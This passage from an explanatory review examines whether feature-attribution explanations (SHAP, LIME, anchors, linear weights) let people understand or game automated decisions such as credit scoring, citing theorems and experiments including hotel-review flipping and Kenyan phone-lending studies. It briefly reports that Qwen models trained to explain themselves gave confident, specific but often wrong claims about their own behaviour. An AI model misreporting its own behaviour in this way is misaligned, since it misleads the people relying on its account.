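Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem Fokkema and colleagues found for certain inputs can arise for any input with SHAP and integrated gradients, if the family of models is flexible enough.

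Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline, which may be a population or a single reference input. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

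The trouble comes from completeness. Two models that use only feature B could both give our applicant a score of 51 and both average 53 across the population. A complete method must then attribute −2 to B in each case. But near the applicant's value of 60, the score could rise with B in one model and fall with B in the other. The averages can still match because the models can score people far from 60 in whatever way makes up the difference. The applicant can't tell from the −2 which model produced it.

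Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this construction works for any local behaviour and any attribution value. Suppose an applicant follows some rule for reading the scores, such as "raise every feature with a negative value". For any such rule, the guaranteed rate of spotting models in which raising the feature helps is no higher than the worst rate of false alarms on models in which raising it hurts, so the rule is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss that ignores the explanation.

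The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true of a population of applicants. It also assumes that the model could be any function in a rich family, including those made of a few straight pieces joined together. Neural networks of ordinary size can represent such functions.

A guarantee about every model in a family is demanding, and the models that break it might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They proved that for a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a random a, the attribution and the slope at a particular input differ in sign between a quarter and a half of the time.

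They also trained small neural networks on eight public datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For each feature, they tested whether the attribution predicted if raising or lowering the feature by up to a tenth of its range would give the higher output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because those networks were fairly simple, but they also failed in many cases. These results are stronger evidence about ordinary models than the theorem is, because the networks weren't designed to make the methods fail.

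As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times. In their example, which has ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries would be enough to find out whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. A bank could quickly run that many queries on its own model, but an applicant with one refusal letter has made only one.

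### What simple models leave open

Bilodeau and colleagues note that attribution methods do recover how a linear model's output responds to changes. But as the example of the three-feature applicant shows, a person can work out the model's weights from SHAP values only if they also know the feature averages, and only for features on which they differ from the average.

Günther and colleagues studied families of models that fall between linear models and arbitrary ones. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the output alone had left possible. The slope at one point is informative if slopes in the family can change only gradually. It is uninformative if the family allows tiny ripples on top of a straight line, even ripples too small to affect any decision noticeably, because the slope on the side of a ripple can be anything. SHAP is informative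 for decision trees only if the number of successive splits is limited.

SHAP scores can be uninformative when features are strongly correlated. If two features are always equal in the data, the scores may carry no information about the model's decisions on real applicants, even for simple functions on a grid. SHAP computes the scores by combining one person's value of the first feature with another person's value of the second, so the scores depend on how the model treats combinations that never occur.

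All these results describe what an applicant can deduce from the explanation and a known family of models. Applicants often know more than that. Someone who is sure that a lender never penalises a higher income doesn't need a SHAP value to know which direction to move in. The explanation then only has to draw attention to income, which it may do well enough, but the applicant still doesn't know how much to raise it or whether the increase will be enough. The theorems therefore limit the usefulness of influence scores most for features whose direction is not obvious, such as the number of credit cards a person holds.

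### Different methods, different advice

Methods can also disagree widely on real data, as they did on the simple function in the first section. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction about one person, using a model that predicts income from census-style data. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first feature, while DiCE, which derives its scores from counterfactuals, ranked the ninth feature highest. The scores also depend on a method's settings, such as how much LIME's altered copies may differ from the original.

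Counterfactual explanations are not unique either. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a typical complex model trained on a German dataset of borrowers. They argue that no further analysis could show which explanation is the true one, because a complicated model has no single internal reason for its output. This is less of a problem for someone who wants to change the decision than for someone who wants to understand it, because the model would accept any of those counterfactuals as an input.

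*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods of scoring feature influence on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Of the data scientists interviewed for the paper, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way of resolving them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more often. But two methods can both give a high score to a feature that the applicant would gain nothing by changing.

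### How often the listed features can change a credit decision

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. They trained credit models on three public datasets and wrote an explanation for every refused applicant, listing up to four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They then checked whether changing any one of the listed features could turn the refusal into an approval, with other features changing only as an unavoidable result.

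A high influence score usually did not show a person what to change. On a dataset of 5,842 people with home equity loans, using a standard linear model (logistic regression), 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations contained no feature that would reverse the decision if changed alone. This is partly because many applicants had no such feature. Of those refused, 22.2% could not have reversed the decision by any permitted change, and another 36.8% would have had to change two or more features together. The remaining 41.0% could have succeeded by changing one feature, but SHAP listed such a feature for only 55% of them, and LIME for only 18%.

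Results varied between datasets. On a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, 74.2% of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, but SHAP listed such a feature for none of them. On the largest dataset, with about 120,000 people, 53.2% of the SHAP explanations included at least one feature that worked.

Some of the listed features, such as age, cannot be changed. Leaving these out helped somewhat, but 70.3% of the SHAP explanations on the home equity data still contained nothing that would work. Cheon and colleagues counted only changes that are possible in reality, so these figures leave out the extra options open to an applicant willing to lie about age or account history.

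Even a feature that can change the decision may have to change in an unexpected way. One applicant in the largest dataset was using 99% of the available credit. A more complex model, built from decision trees, would have approved the loan at 66%, refused it at 55%, and approved it again below about 50%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, changing income would have brought approval only if it fell by at least 581. If this applicant had read "income" on a refusal letter and reported a higher one, truthfully or not, the model would still have refused the loan.

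## Does what a person learns from one decision apply to other cases?

Suppose a refused applicant uses an explanation to change the right feature in the right direction. The applicant might then want to make a larger change, try the same thing at another lender, or recommend it to a friend. That is risky if the explanation described only one case, because the applicant usually can't tell which other cases are similar enough for the lesson to apply.

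### How far a local explanation reaches

LIME gives more weight to altered copies of an input that closely resemble it, and someone has to choose how quickly that weight falls off as the copies become less similar. A narrow setting makes LIME's formula describe how the model treats people very similar to the applicant, while a wide one makes it average over people who may be quite different. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider this choice hard to make well, especially when there are many features. They also cite earlier work which proved that an important feature can vanish from a LIME explanation when one setting changes. The applicant receives the feature weights without being told which settings were used to produce them.

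*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), by the inventors of LIME, illustrates the problem with a model that predicts a person earns less than $50,000 a year. LIME lists the features that influenced the prediction. The list may be accurate for that person, but a reader can't tell which other people it applies to, or for whom LIME's formula approximates the model poorly.

An accurate explanation of one house's price can mislead the owner of another house by a factor of nearly four. In an example from *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026), small houses are priced at $63,000 per thousand square feet and houses of over 2,500 square feet at $240,000. An extra 400 square feet then adds about $25,000 to the price of a small house and $96,000 to that of a large one.

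A decision-maker could state how far an explanation reaches if it knew how quickly the model's slopes can change. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying information of this kind, about the stability of the model, alongside the explanation. Take the applicant from the earlier sections who has 40 on feature A and is 9 points short, and suppose that the model is now curved. The slope for A is 0.5 at the applicant's present value, and it can't change by more than 0.01 for each point that A moves. If the applicant raises A by d points, the score must therefore rise by at least

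0.5d − 0.005d²

If the present slope stayed constant, the applicant could gain 9 by raising A by 18, but that rise guarantees a gain of only 7.4. To be sure of gaining 9, the applicant has to raise A by 24. The guaranteed gain peaks at 12.5, for a rise of 50, so this explanation could not assure someone who was 13 points short that any change to A would be enough. The applicant could not have worked out these guarantees without the figure of 0.01.

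### When a feature counts differently elsewhere

A feature's influence can even reverse direction from one input to the next. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained a neural network to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The word "not" pushes the output towards positive in "This movie is not bad", but towards negative in a sentence containing "not good". LIME's explanations of the two sentences are both accurate, but a reader who saw only the first might conclude that "not" makes sentences more positive.

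Something similar happens when a model uses different features for different groups. Suppose a lender scores employees on income and self-employed people on savings, giving 1 point per £1,000 in both cases. Half of the applicants are employees, and income, savings and employment status vary independently. One employee's income is £8,000 below average and their savings are £20,000 below average. Savings have no effect on this employee's score, but the SHAP value for savings is −5, close to the −6 for income.

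SHAP gets the −5 by averaging over the possible orders of filling in an applicant's details. In half of the orders, savings are filled in before employment status, when there is still a 50% chance that savings matter, so they subtract 10 points. In the other half, the applicant is already known to be an employee, so savings subtract nothing. An employee who saved more because of the −5 would gain nothing, while a self-employed friend who did the same would gain a point for every £1,000.

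Amoukou and Brunel prove that SHAP can behave this way in any model that switches between linear formulas, as many neural networks do. They propose grouping cases in which the same features matter, then reporting each feature's importance within the group. This should separate the employees from the self-employed. However, they measure importance by how much accuracy the model loses without a feature, so the result doesn't show an applicant in which direction to change it.

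A local explanation of a text also covers only the words in that text. LIME, for example, only deletes words, as *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes. The explanation of a CV might show that "volunteer" lowers the score, but it can't show that "Python" would raise it if the CV doesn't mention Python, so the applicant has to guess what to add. Loan applications have less of this problem because everyone has an income and a level of debt, although a list of four reasons still leaves out the other features.

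What a person learns from one decision may also not apply to the next if a different model makes it. Wang and colleagues explained one model's predictions of diabetes risk and then asked people about a related model of heart disease risk. Blood sugar affected the two predictions in opposite directions, and its weight was about five times smaller in the second model. In interviews with 16 students, those who received no explanation of the second model tended to apply the first model's weights to it. In a follow-up study of 400 people, which covered health risks and air pollution, participants generally understood the second model best if they saw how each weight differed from the first model's. A borrower who relies on one lender's explanation when applying to another doesn't have that comparison.

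Similarly, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people in two earlier studies drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations based on local influence scores.

### Anchors: explanations with a stated range

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed anchors as a remedy. An anchor is a rule that is almost always enough to produce the model's decision, whatever the rest of the input contains. For the sentence above, the rule is that both "not" and "bad" appear. If either word is missing, the reader knows the explanation doesn't apply.

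Two quantities define a good anchor. Its precision is the probability that an altered copy z of the input x gets the same decision as x, provided that z still meets the rule A:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A )

A rule's coverage is the share of all altered copies of the input that meet it. The method starts with an empty rule and tries adding each condition that is true of the input. It tests each candidate rule by running altered copies that meet it through the model, then keeps the most precise candidates and tries extending them in the same way. Among the rules that very probably have a precision of at least 95%, it picks the one with the highest coverage.

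One of the models in the paper predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. For one loan, the anchor is a FICO score (a standard American credit score) of 649 or less, which is enough for the model to predict "bad loan". For another, a FICO score between 649 and 699 together with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000 is enough for it to predict "good loan".

The second rule would be much more useful than the first to someone trying to game the model. From the first, a refused applicant learns that asking for a smaller loan will almost certainly fail while their FICO score is 649 or lower, but not whether 650 would be enough. Anyone with a suitable score could follow the second. For example, an applicant with a score of 670 who wanted $12,000 could ask for $9,000 and quietly borrow the rest elsewhere. An anchor for an approval therefore reveals more than an anchor for a refusal, and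 the American rules on stating reasons apply to refusals.

The 95% is an average over altered copies, so an applicant who makes an unusual change may be one of the exceptions. Günther and colleagues prove that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, people can't reliably infer anything about its other predictions from an anchor with less than perfect precision. They can with a perfect anchor, because every input it covers gets the same decision.

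Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people know when to apply an explanation. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output for new cases, but only when they felt very confident. On an income dataset, students who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. Students who had seen one anchor made predictions in only 43% of cases but were always right. In a task that involved answering questions about a photograph, students made predictions in 72% of cases after seeing one LIME explanation, up from 40%, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 58%.

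Anchors did not always do better than LIME. Both led to about 98% accuracy on a dataset about reoffending, and LIME did slightly better on the income data after a second explanation. The study was also small, but it suggests that a local explanation can make people more confident about new cases without making them more accurate.

An anchor states which cases it applies to, and these can be a small share of the total. In a simulation with models built from decision trees, the average anchor applied to 28% of the Lending Club cases and 5% of the reoffending cases. A simulated user who applied a single LIME explanation to every case was right in about 80% of the Lending Club cases and about 72% of the reoffending cases.

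Anchors are narrowest near the threshold, where an applicant has the most to gain from gaming. In one example from the paper, a model gave a person a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, occupation and marital status. Such a rule applies to almost no one else. But a long anchor might still help a refused applicant, because it suggests that the case was close and that many different changes could reverse the decision.

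### Linear models, where one explanation can disclose the rule

In a linear model a feature has the same slope everywhere, so the neighbourhood is the whole range of inputs. Suppose the lender tells the three-feature applicant that their score was 51 and that the slopes for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The applicant has a friend with 70 on A, 50 on B and 60 on C. Compared with the applicant's own 40, 60 and 65, the friend's features give a score of

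51 + 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 62

The threshold is 60, so the friend would pass. Günther and colleagues note that one output and all the slopes determine a linear function, so the applicant can predict anyone's score this way. Without knowing the score of 51, the applicant could still work out that the friend is 11 points ahead.

The lender has then revealed its scoring formula, although it meant only to explain one refusal. Reason codes without numbers, or the largest slope alone, don't reveal the formula, and SHAP values don't necessarily reveal it either, as the last section showed. The applicant must also know that the model is linear, because a curved model could have the same score and slopes at that one point.

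Linear models of text are harder to disclose this way. Such a model has a weight for each of perhaps thousands of words, and an explanation of one document shows only the weights of the words in it. Those weights apply to every other document, but the next one may contain few of the same words.

### An experiment with hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) directly tested whether people can use what they learn from explanations to change a model's output on new cases. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task people do with only about 60% accuracy. A linear model that weighs individual words reached 87.8%, and BERT, a neural network for language, reached 89.8%.

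The researchers recruited 173 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and divided them into seven groups of about 25. Each person worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each review, they guessed how the model had classified it, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident in its classification or, ideally, switch to the other one (a "flip"). Each person earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flip.

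Participants were not allowed to change the experience the review described. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but couldn't invent a rude receptionist. The researchers rejected submissions that broke this rule. A fake review remains fake after such edits, so getting the model to classify it as genuine is gaming in the sense used here.

In both kinds of round, everyone could see the model's classification and confidence update as they typed. Explanations appeared only in the training rounds, as highlighted words. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another from integrated gradients. Two more groups saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The linear model agreed with BERT 88.2% of the time. One of these two groups also saw a global explanation, meaning one that was the same for every review. It listed the 20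 words that the linear model most strongly associated with each class.

| Model | Explanation in training rounds | Reviews flipped in training | Reviews flipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | Linear imitator's weights | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| BERT | Linear imitator's weights and word list | 40.6% | 31.6% |
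| Linear model | None | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Linear model | Its own weights | 36.7% | 16.0% |

The training and test reviews were different, and some may have been harder to flip, so the best comparison is with the group that saw no explanation in the same kind of round. Integrated gradients helped people flip the reviews it explained, but made almost no difference in the test, when the highlights were gone. LIME did not help in training or the test. Its test result looks worse than having no explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. The group with the word list did much better in training and kept most of the advantage in the test. Arora and colleagues estimate that advantage at 18.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.8 to 26.6.

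LIME failed even though participants followed its explanations closely. When people in that group replaced a word, the first one they replaced was among the most highlighted fifth 67% of the time, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. But the words LIME highlighted had little effect on BERT, and editing them lowered its confidence less than editing the words integrated gradients highlighted.

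The results for the linear model are harder to explain. Its weights apply to every review, so what participants learned from one review should in principle have helped with others. Seeing the weights helped greatly in training, but the flip rate in the test rounds was 16.0%, compared with 15.0% without the weights. The most likely reason is that participants saw the weights only as highlights on the words of each review. They had to remember words from earlier reviews, and many of those words would not have appeared in the next one.

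Seeing the linear model's weights may have helped people slightly, but not enough to flip reviews. In the test rounds, people who had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average, against 5.9 for those who hadn't. This difference is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text, but only at 10% according to its table of effects, which gives a confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0. Since that interval includes zero, the result is weak evidence that anything carried over.

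The imitator's weights without the word list gave an in-between result, with 21.3% of test reviews flipped compared with 12.4%, a difference that is also significant only at the 10% level. The clear success came from a short, fixed list of words. Such a list is easier to memorise than changing highlights, and it includes words that a review doesn't yet contain. About 18% of the insertions in the test rounds used words from the list. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages, but both come from giving people information about the model in general.

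Participants could lower the models' confidence even though they could not predict the models' classifications. They guessed correctly between 53% and 61% of the time in every group, and no explanation reliably improved their guesses. To lower a model's confidence, it is enough to know a few words that push the output one way, but predicting the classification requires weighing the whole review.

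In one respect, the experiment made gaming easier than it would be for most applicants. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for about 225 texts. An applicant who waits weeks for each decision can't experiment like this (a later section discusses repeated attempts). Even so, the most successful group failed to flip about two-thirds of the test reviews.

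### Newer models and other data

BERT dates from 2018 and is far weaker than current language models. More recent studies have used newer models or different data, but they asked people, or other AI models, to predict a model's output on new inputs. Explanations made no difference to that task in the hotel experiment, so a poor result on it does not prove that the same explanations would be useless for editing.

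Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, studied three detectors of ChatGPT-written text, two of them closely related to BERT. The 36 participants predicted a detector's decisions on one set of documents, studied explanations of its decisions on another set, and then tried the first set again. LIME lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 64.4%. Anchors had succeeded in 2018, but on this harder task neither they nor SHAP significantly improved accuracy. Participants still rated LIME the most useful of the three methods.

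Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) also relied on ratings in their fake-review study, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. They had 166 people compare highlighted words with explanations written by a language model. People rated the written explanations higher on understandability, satisfaction and perceived trust. Given the result for LIME, such ratings are poor evidence that people could apply an explanation to another review.

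Current language models can also explain their own answers in words. These explanations are quite different from influence scores, but they raise the same question of whether what a person learns from one case applies to others. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to an altered version, such as one about a sports car. They predicted better when they could read GPT-4's explanation of the first answer. AI judges also improved, though the stronger judge gained only about half as much as the weaker one because it already predicted well without explanations.

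How much explanations help people predict a model's output in other cases seems to depend on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise related news articles, but were much less useful for predicting its medical suggestions.

The results are worse with newer models and less predictable behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes by two models from the Qwen family, one of them very large. Five other AI models predicted what each Qwen model would do when the prompt changed, and seeing its explanations did not make their predictions more accurate. Training the Qwen models to explain their behaviour better helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models'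 explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. An applicant who acted on such a wrong claim would be worse off than one who received a vaguer explanation and stayed cautious.

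## What do people do when they are told the true weights?

The explanations in the last two sections were often incomplete or misleading, so it is hard to tell how much of people's trouble came from the explanations and how much from the people themselves. Two experiments avoid this problem by giving participants the exact weights of a short linear rule.

### Ten hours to spend on a college application

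In September 2024, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran an online survey of 100 people in the United States. Participants had to advise a relative on how to spend 10 hours preparing a college application. A bar chart showed the weight that an AI system gave to each part of the application, and these weights were its entire decision rule. Some participants saw two features, a CV and a cover letter, while others saw those two plus an interview and a LinkedIn profile. In both versions, about half of the participants saw roughly equal weights and the rest saw unequal ones.

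Each feature had a score out of 100. The first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each. As with the quadratic cost described earlier, each further point takes more effort, so it helps to spread the hours across features to some extent.

When the two features had unequal weights, the CV counted for 0.78 and the cover letter for 0.22. Each of the first four hours on the CV adds 5 × 0.78 = 3.9 to the total score, and each of the next four adds 1.95. An hour on the cover letter adds 1.1 at first, so the first eight hours should go to the CV. A ninth hour on the CV would add only 0.78, so the remaining two should go to the cover letter.

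| Features | Best plan | Participants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Two, equal weights | No more than 6 hours on either | 21 of 27 |
| Four, equal weights | No more than 4 hours on any | 14 of 25 |
| Two, unequal weights | 8 hours on the CV, 2 on the cover letter | 5 of 24 |
| Four, unequal weights | 8 hours on the interview, 2 on the CV and cover letter, none on LinkedIn | 1 of 24 |

These counts exaggerate how much harder people found the unequal weights. Someone who ignored the chart and divided the hours evenly would have got both of the equal cases right and both of the unequal ones wrong. There are 286 ways to divide the time among four features in whole hours, of which 68 are optimal when the weights are equal and only 3 when they are unequal. Ebrahimi and colleagues also used a fairer measure, how far each participant's total score fell short of the best possible one. The shortfall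 was again larger with unequal weights, and it grew with the number of features.

Most of the wrong answers in the two-feature case were probably not very costly. On average, participants there spent 2.13 hours too few on the CV, so they gave it about 5.9 hours instead of 8. The weights show what different plans would gain:

| Hours on CV | Hours on cover letter | Gain in total score |
|---|---|---|
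| 8 | 2 | 25.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 14.4 |

Someone who chose six hours and four, close to the average answer, would still get 93% of the possible gain. Whether the missing 7% matters depends on how far the starting score is from the threshold. The relative's application started at 44.4. If the college's threshold were 65, every plan in the table except the last would succeed, but if it were 70, only the best plan would.

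### Why people gave the most important feature too little

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that people see large weights as smaller than they are and small weights as larger. They describe this with a formula that economists use for the way people misjudge probabilities, called the Prelec function:

p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ)

If γ is 1, people perceive the weights correctly. Lower values of γ mean stronger distortion. With two features, p gives the perceived weight of the more important one, and the other feature gets the rest. For example, if γ is 0.64, people perceive the CV's weight of 0.78 as 0.66 and the cover letter's weight of 0.22 as 0.34.

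The value 0.64 comes from the participants' choices. After someone has spent four hours on the CV, another hour would raise the CV by 2.5 points or the cover letter by 5. Switching to the cover letter then makes sense only if the CV's weight is less than twice the cover letter's, or below two-thirds. A person would see the CV's weight of 0.78 as less than two-thirds only if their γ were about 0.64 or lower. For the participants with four unequal features, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 0.55, which means a stronger distortion.

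In the four-feature case, participants spent an average of 3.9 hours on the interview instead of the 8 it warranted. They spent about 1.8 hours on LinkedIn, which warranted none, and 18 of the 24 gave it some time. They spent the remaining 4.3 hours on the CV and the cover letter, which together warranted 2.

People may have made these mistakes for reasons other than misperceiving the weights. The best plan puts no time into LinkedIn, so the only possible mistake there is to spend too much. People can spend at most 2 hours too many on the interview, but up to 8 too few. Even people who divided their time at random would therefore seem to underrate the interview and overrate LinkedIn. Ebrahimi and colleagues also mention that some people may not like to leave a feature untouched.

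Some participants also seem to have tried to fix the weakest part of the application, the CV, which started at 40 while every other feature started at 60 or more. When the weights were equal, everyone who chose a poor plan spent too long on the CV. This habit would have helped in the two-feature case with unequal weights, where the CV was also the most important feature, but would have hurt in the four-feature case, where the interview mattered most. That may partly explain why the error was about twice as large in the four-feature case.

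A few participants made the opposite mistake and put all 10 hours into one feature. As the table above shows, this was a good guess with two unequal features, and it required no arithmetic.

The survey took about five and a half minutes and paid $16 an hour, or roughly $1.50 per person. Someone applying to a real college might calculate more carefully. But the survey was easier than most real cases, because it stated exactly how much each hour would achieve.

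### When poor gaming hurts the decision-maker

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that people's mistakes in gaming a model can help or hurt the decision-maker, depending on who makes them.

An applicant who misperceives the weights also miscalculates their own score. Suppose a college weights the CV at 0.78 and the cover letter at 0.22, with a threshold of 60, but applicants think the weights are 0.66 and 0.34. An applicant with 75 on the CV and 20 on the cover letter really scores 62.9 but calculates 56.3, so they work on the application unnecessarily. An applicant with 50 and 90 really scores 58.8 but calculates 63.6, so they do nothing and get rejected. Someone who has already been rejected can't make this second mistake, at least not on the next attempt. Misperceived weights can also lead to the mistakes described earlier, such as stopping short of the threshold or giving up a plan that would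 have worked.

Some of the people who fail in these ways are people the decision-maker would have wanted to accept. Suppose 100 loan applicants are just below the threshold and could all pass by gaming perfectly. The lender earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. If 70 would repay and 30 would default, the lender earns 70 − 30 = 40 when they all pass, but only 20 when mistakes keep out half of each group. If 30 would repay and 70 would default, the lender loses 40 when they all pass, and the same mistakes reduce that loss to 20.

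The cost of a default matters too. If it is five times what a repaid loan earns, the lender loses money even on the group in which 70 out of 100 repay, and so it benefits from their mistakes. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove the general rule for a decision-maker that does not allow for these biases. Poor gaming hurts it if, among the people who would have succeeded with perfect gaming but fail because of their mistakes, the value of the qualified outweighs the harm from the unqualified. (The proposition as printed has the two conditions the wrong way round, but the proof and the discussion agree with the example here.)

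A decision-maker that knows about applicants' biases and adjusts its rule may still do worse than it would if applicants gamed the rule perfectly. This happened in one of the paper's simulations, while qualified applicants were better off on average, partly because the adjusted rule accepted some of them without any effort.

Ebrahimi and colleagues presented this work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. *Beyond Rational Illusion*, a 2026 paper from another machine-learning conference, proposes training models on the assumption that applicants have psychological biases. It draws on prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose between risky options.

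### Paying people in Kenya for how they use their phones

A much larger experiment paid people to change their real behaviour. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes the design in an online appendix published by the American Economic Association, and the main results are in an October 2025 manuscript.

The experiment imitated "digital credit", in which an app decides how much to lend a person based on how they use their phone. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Borrowers were already gaming these apps. The manuscript cites a news report about a man who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

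Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app made payments instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 facts about each person's phone use, such as how many calls they made and when they charged the battery, but not what they said or wrote.

Every week, participants could accept a "challenge". In some weeks the app simply offered a fixed payment, which let the researchers record people's normal behaviour. In others, it paid for a specific behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The challenges in the final weeks, from November 2019 to January 2020, were more like a real decision. In one, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from a participant's phone use that they had a high income. Others rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married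 or good with technology, among other things.

In these final weeks, the researchers randomized whether participants saw the rule. In the opaque arm, people learned only which characteristic the app was predicting and how much they could earn. In the transparent arm, they also saw the full formula in plain words, including the payment for each behaviour, and a calculator with sliders that showed what any combination would earn. Focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app stated payments as, for example, 3 shillings per 10 texts rather than 0.3 per text. Once participants had seen the rule for a characteristic, they never received an opaque challenge for it.

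Sending fewer texts does not raise anyone's income, so participants who changed their phone use for these payments were gaming in the sense used here.

### Hidden and disclosed rules

For each rule and each behaviour in it, Björkegren and colleagues estimated whether people had moved in the direction that the rule rewarded:

| Estimated effect on behaviour | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
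| In the rewarded direction | 38.5% | 75.4% |
| In the rewarded direction and statistically significant | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| In the opposite direction | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| In the opposite direction and statistically significant | 21.1% | 3.5% |

Most of these effects were too small or too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The significant ones suggest that disclosure helped mainly by stopping people from changing their behavior in the wrong direction. The share of all effects that were significant and in the rewarded direction hardly changed, but the share that were significant and in the opposite direction fell from about a fifth to almost zero.

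People who had to guess the rule did worse than chance. The income rule shows how this can happen. In the training data, people with higher incomes made more calls but sent fewer texts, which few participants would have known. Participants who did not see the rule sent about 12 more texts than usual and made about 5 fewer calls, the opposite of what it rewarded, while those who saw it sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls. None of these four changes is statistically significant on its own, but they fit the pattern across all the rules.

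One would expect an explanation to help most in a case like this, where common sense does not show which direction the rule rewards.

### What it costs to change each behaviour

Björkegren and colleagues estimated how easily people could change each behaviour, using the weeks when the app paid for only one behaviour. They assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ costs a person ½cΔ², so someone paid β per unit does best to change it by β/c. They varied β at random and estimated c from the responses. Responses were roughly proportional to the payment, as the formula predicts, although people reacted less to deductions than to rewards.

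The table gives some of the estimates and the weekly change each implies for a typical participant who gets one cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Change for one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

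People could easily change how many texts they sent, because texts were cheap. They could change how many they received almost as easily, perhaps because people who send more texts get more replies. Changing their calls was harder, and changing anything that depended on many other people or on an average was harder still.

The individual figures are rough. In a simpler analysis, each cent per text produced 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16.1. The large differences between behaviours are more reliable than the exact values.

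People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others. Most of the variation had no visible cause. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the model found changing twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

These costs may be difficult to find without an experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts in relevant fields, to predict how much Kenyan phone users would change each behaviour for money. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. But one respondent pointed out that someone paid per second of calling could ring a friend and leave the line open all day.

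### A rule trained to expect gaming

With these costs, a decision-maker can train a rule on the behaviour that the rule itself would cause. An ordinary linear regression chooses a constant α and a weight β so that α + βx is as close as possible to the right payment y, where x is a person's normal behaviour. The gaming-resistant rule takes account of the expected response β/c as well. For a single feature, it minimises the average of

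(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

A larger weight makes better use of the feature but also gives people more reason to change it. The best weight balances the two.

If everyone responded by the same amount, gaming would not make the rule less accurate. If every participant sends 10 fewer texts, the differences between them stay the same, and the decision-maker can correct for the shift by changing the rule's constant. But if half of them send 20 fewer and the other half change nothing, the number of texts partly measures who is good at gaming. The gaming-resistant rule therefore puts less weight on features that some people can change much more easily than others. In Kenya, these were also the easiest features to change on average.

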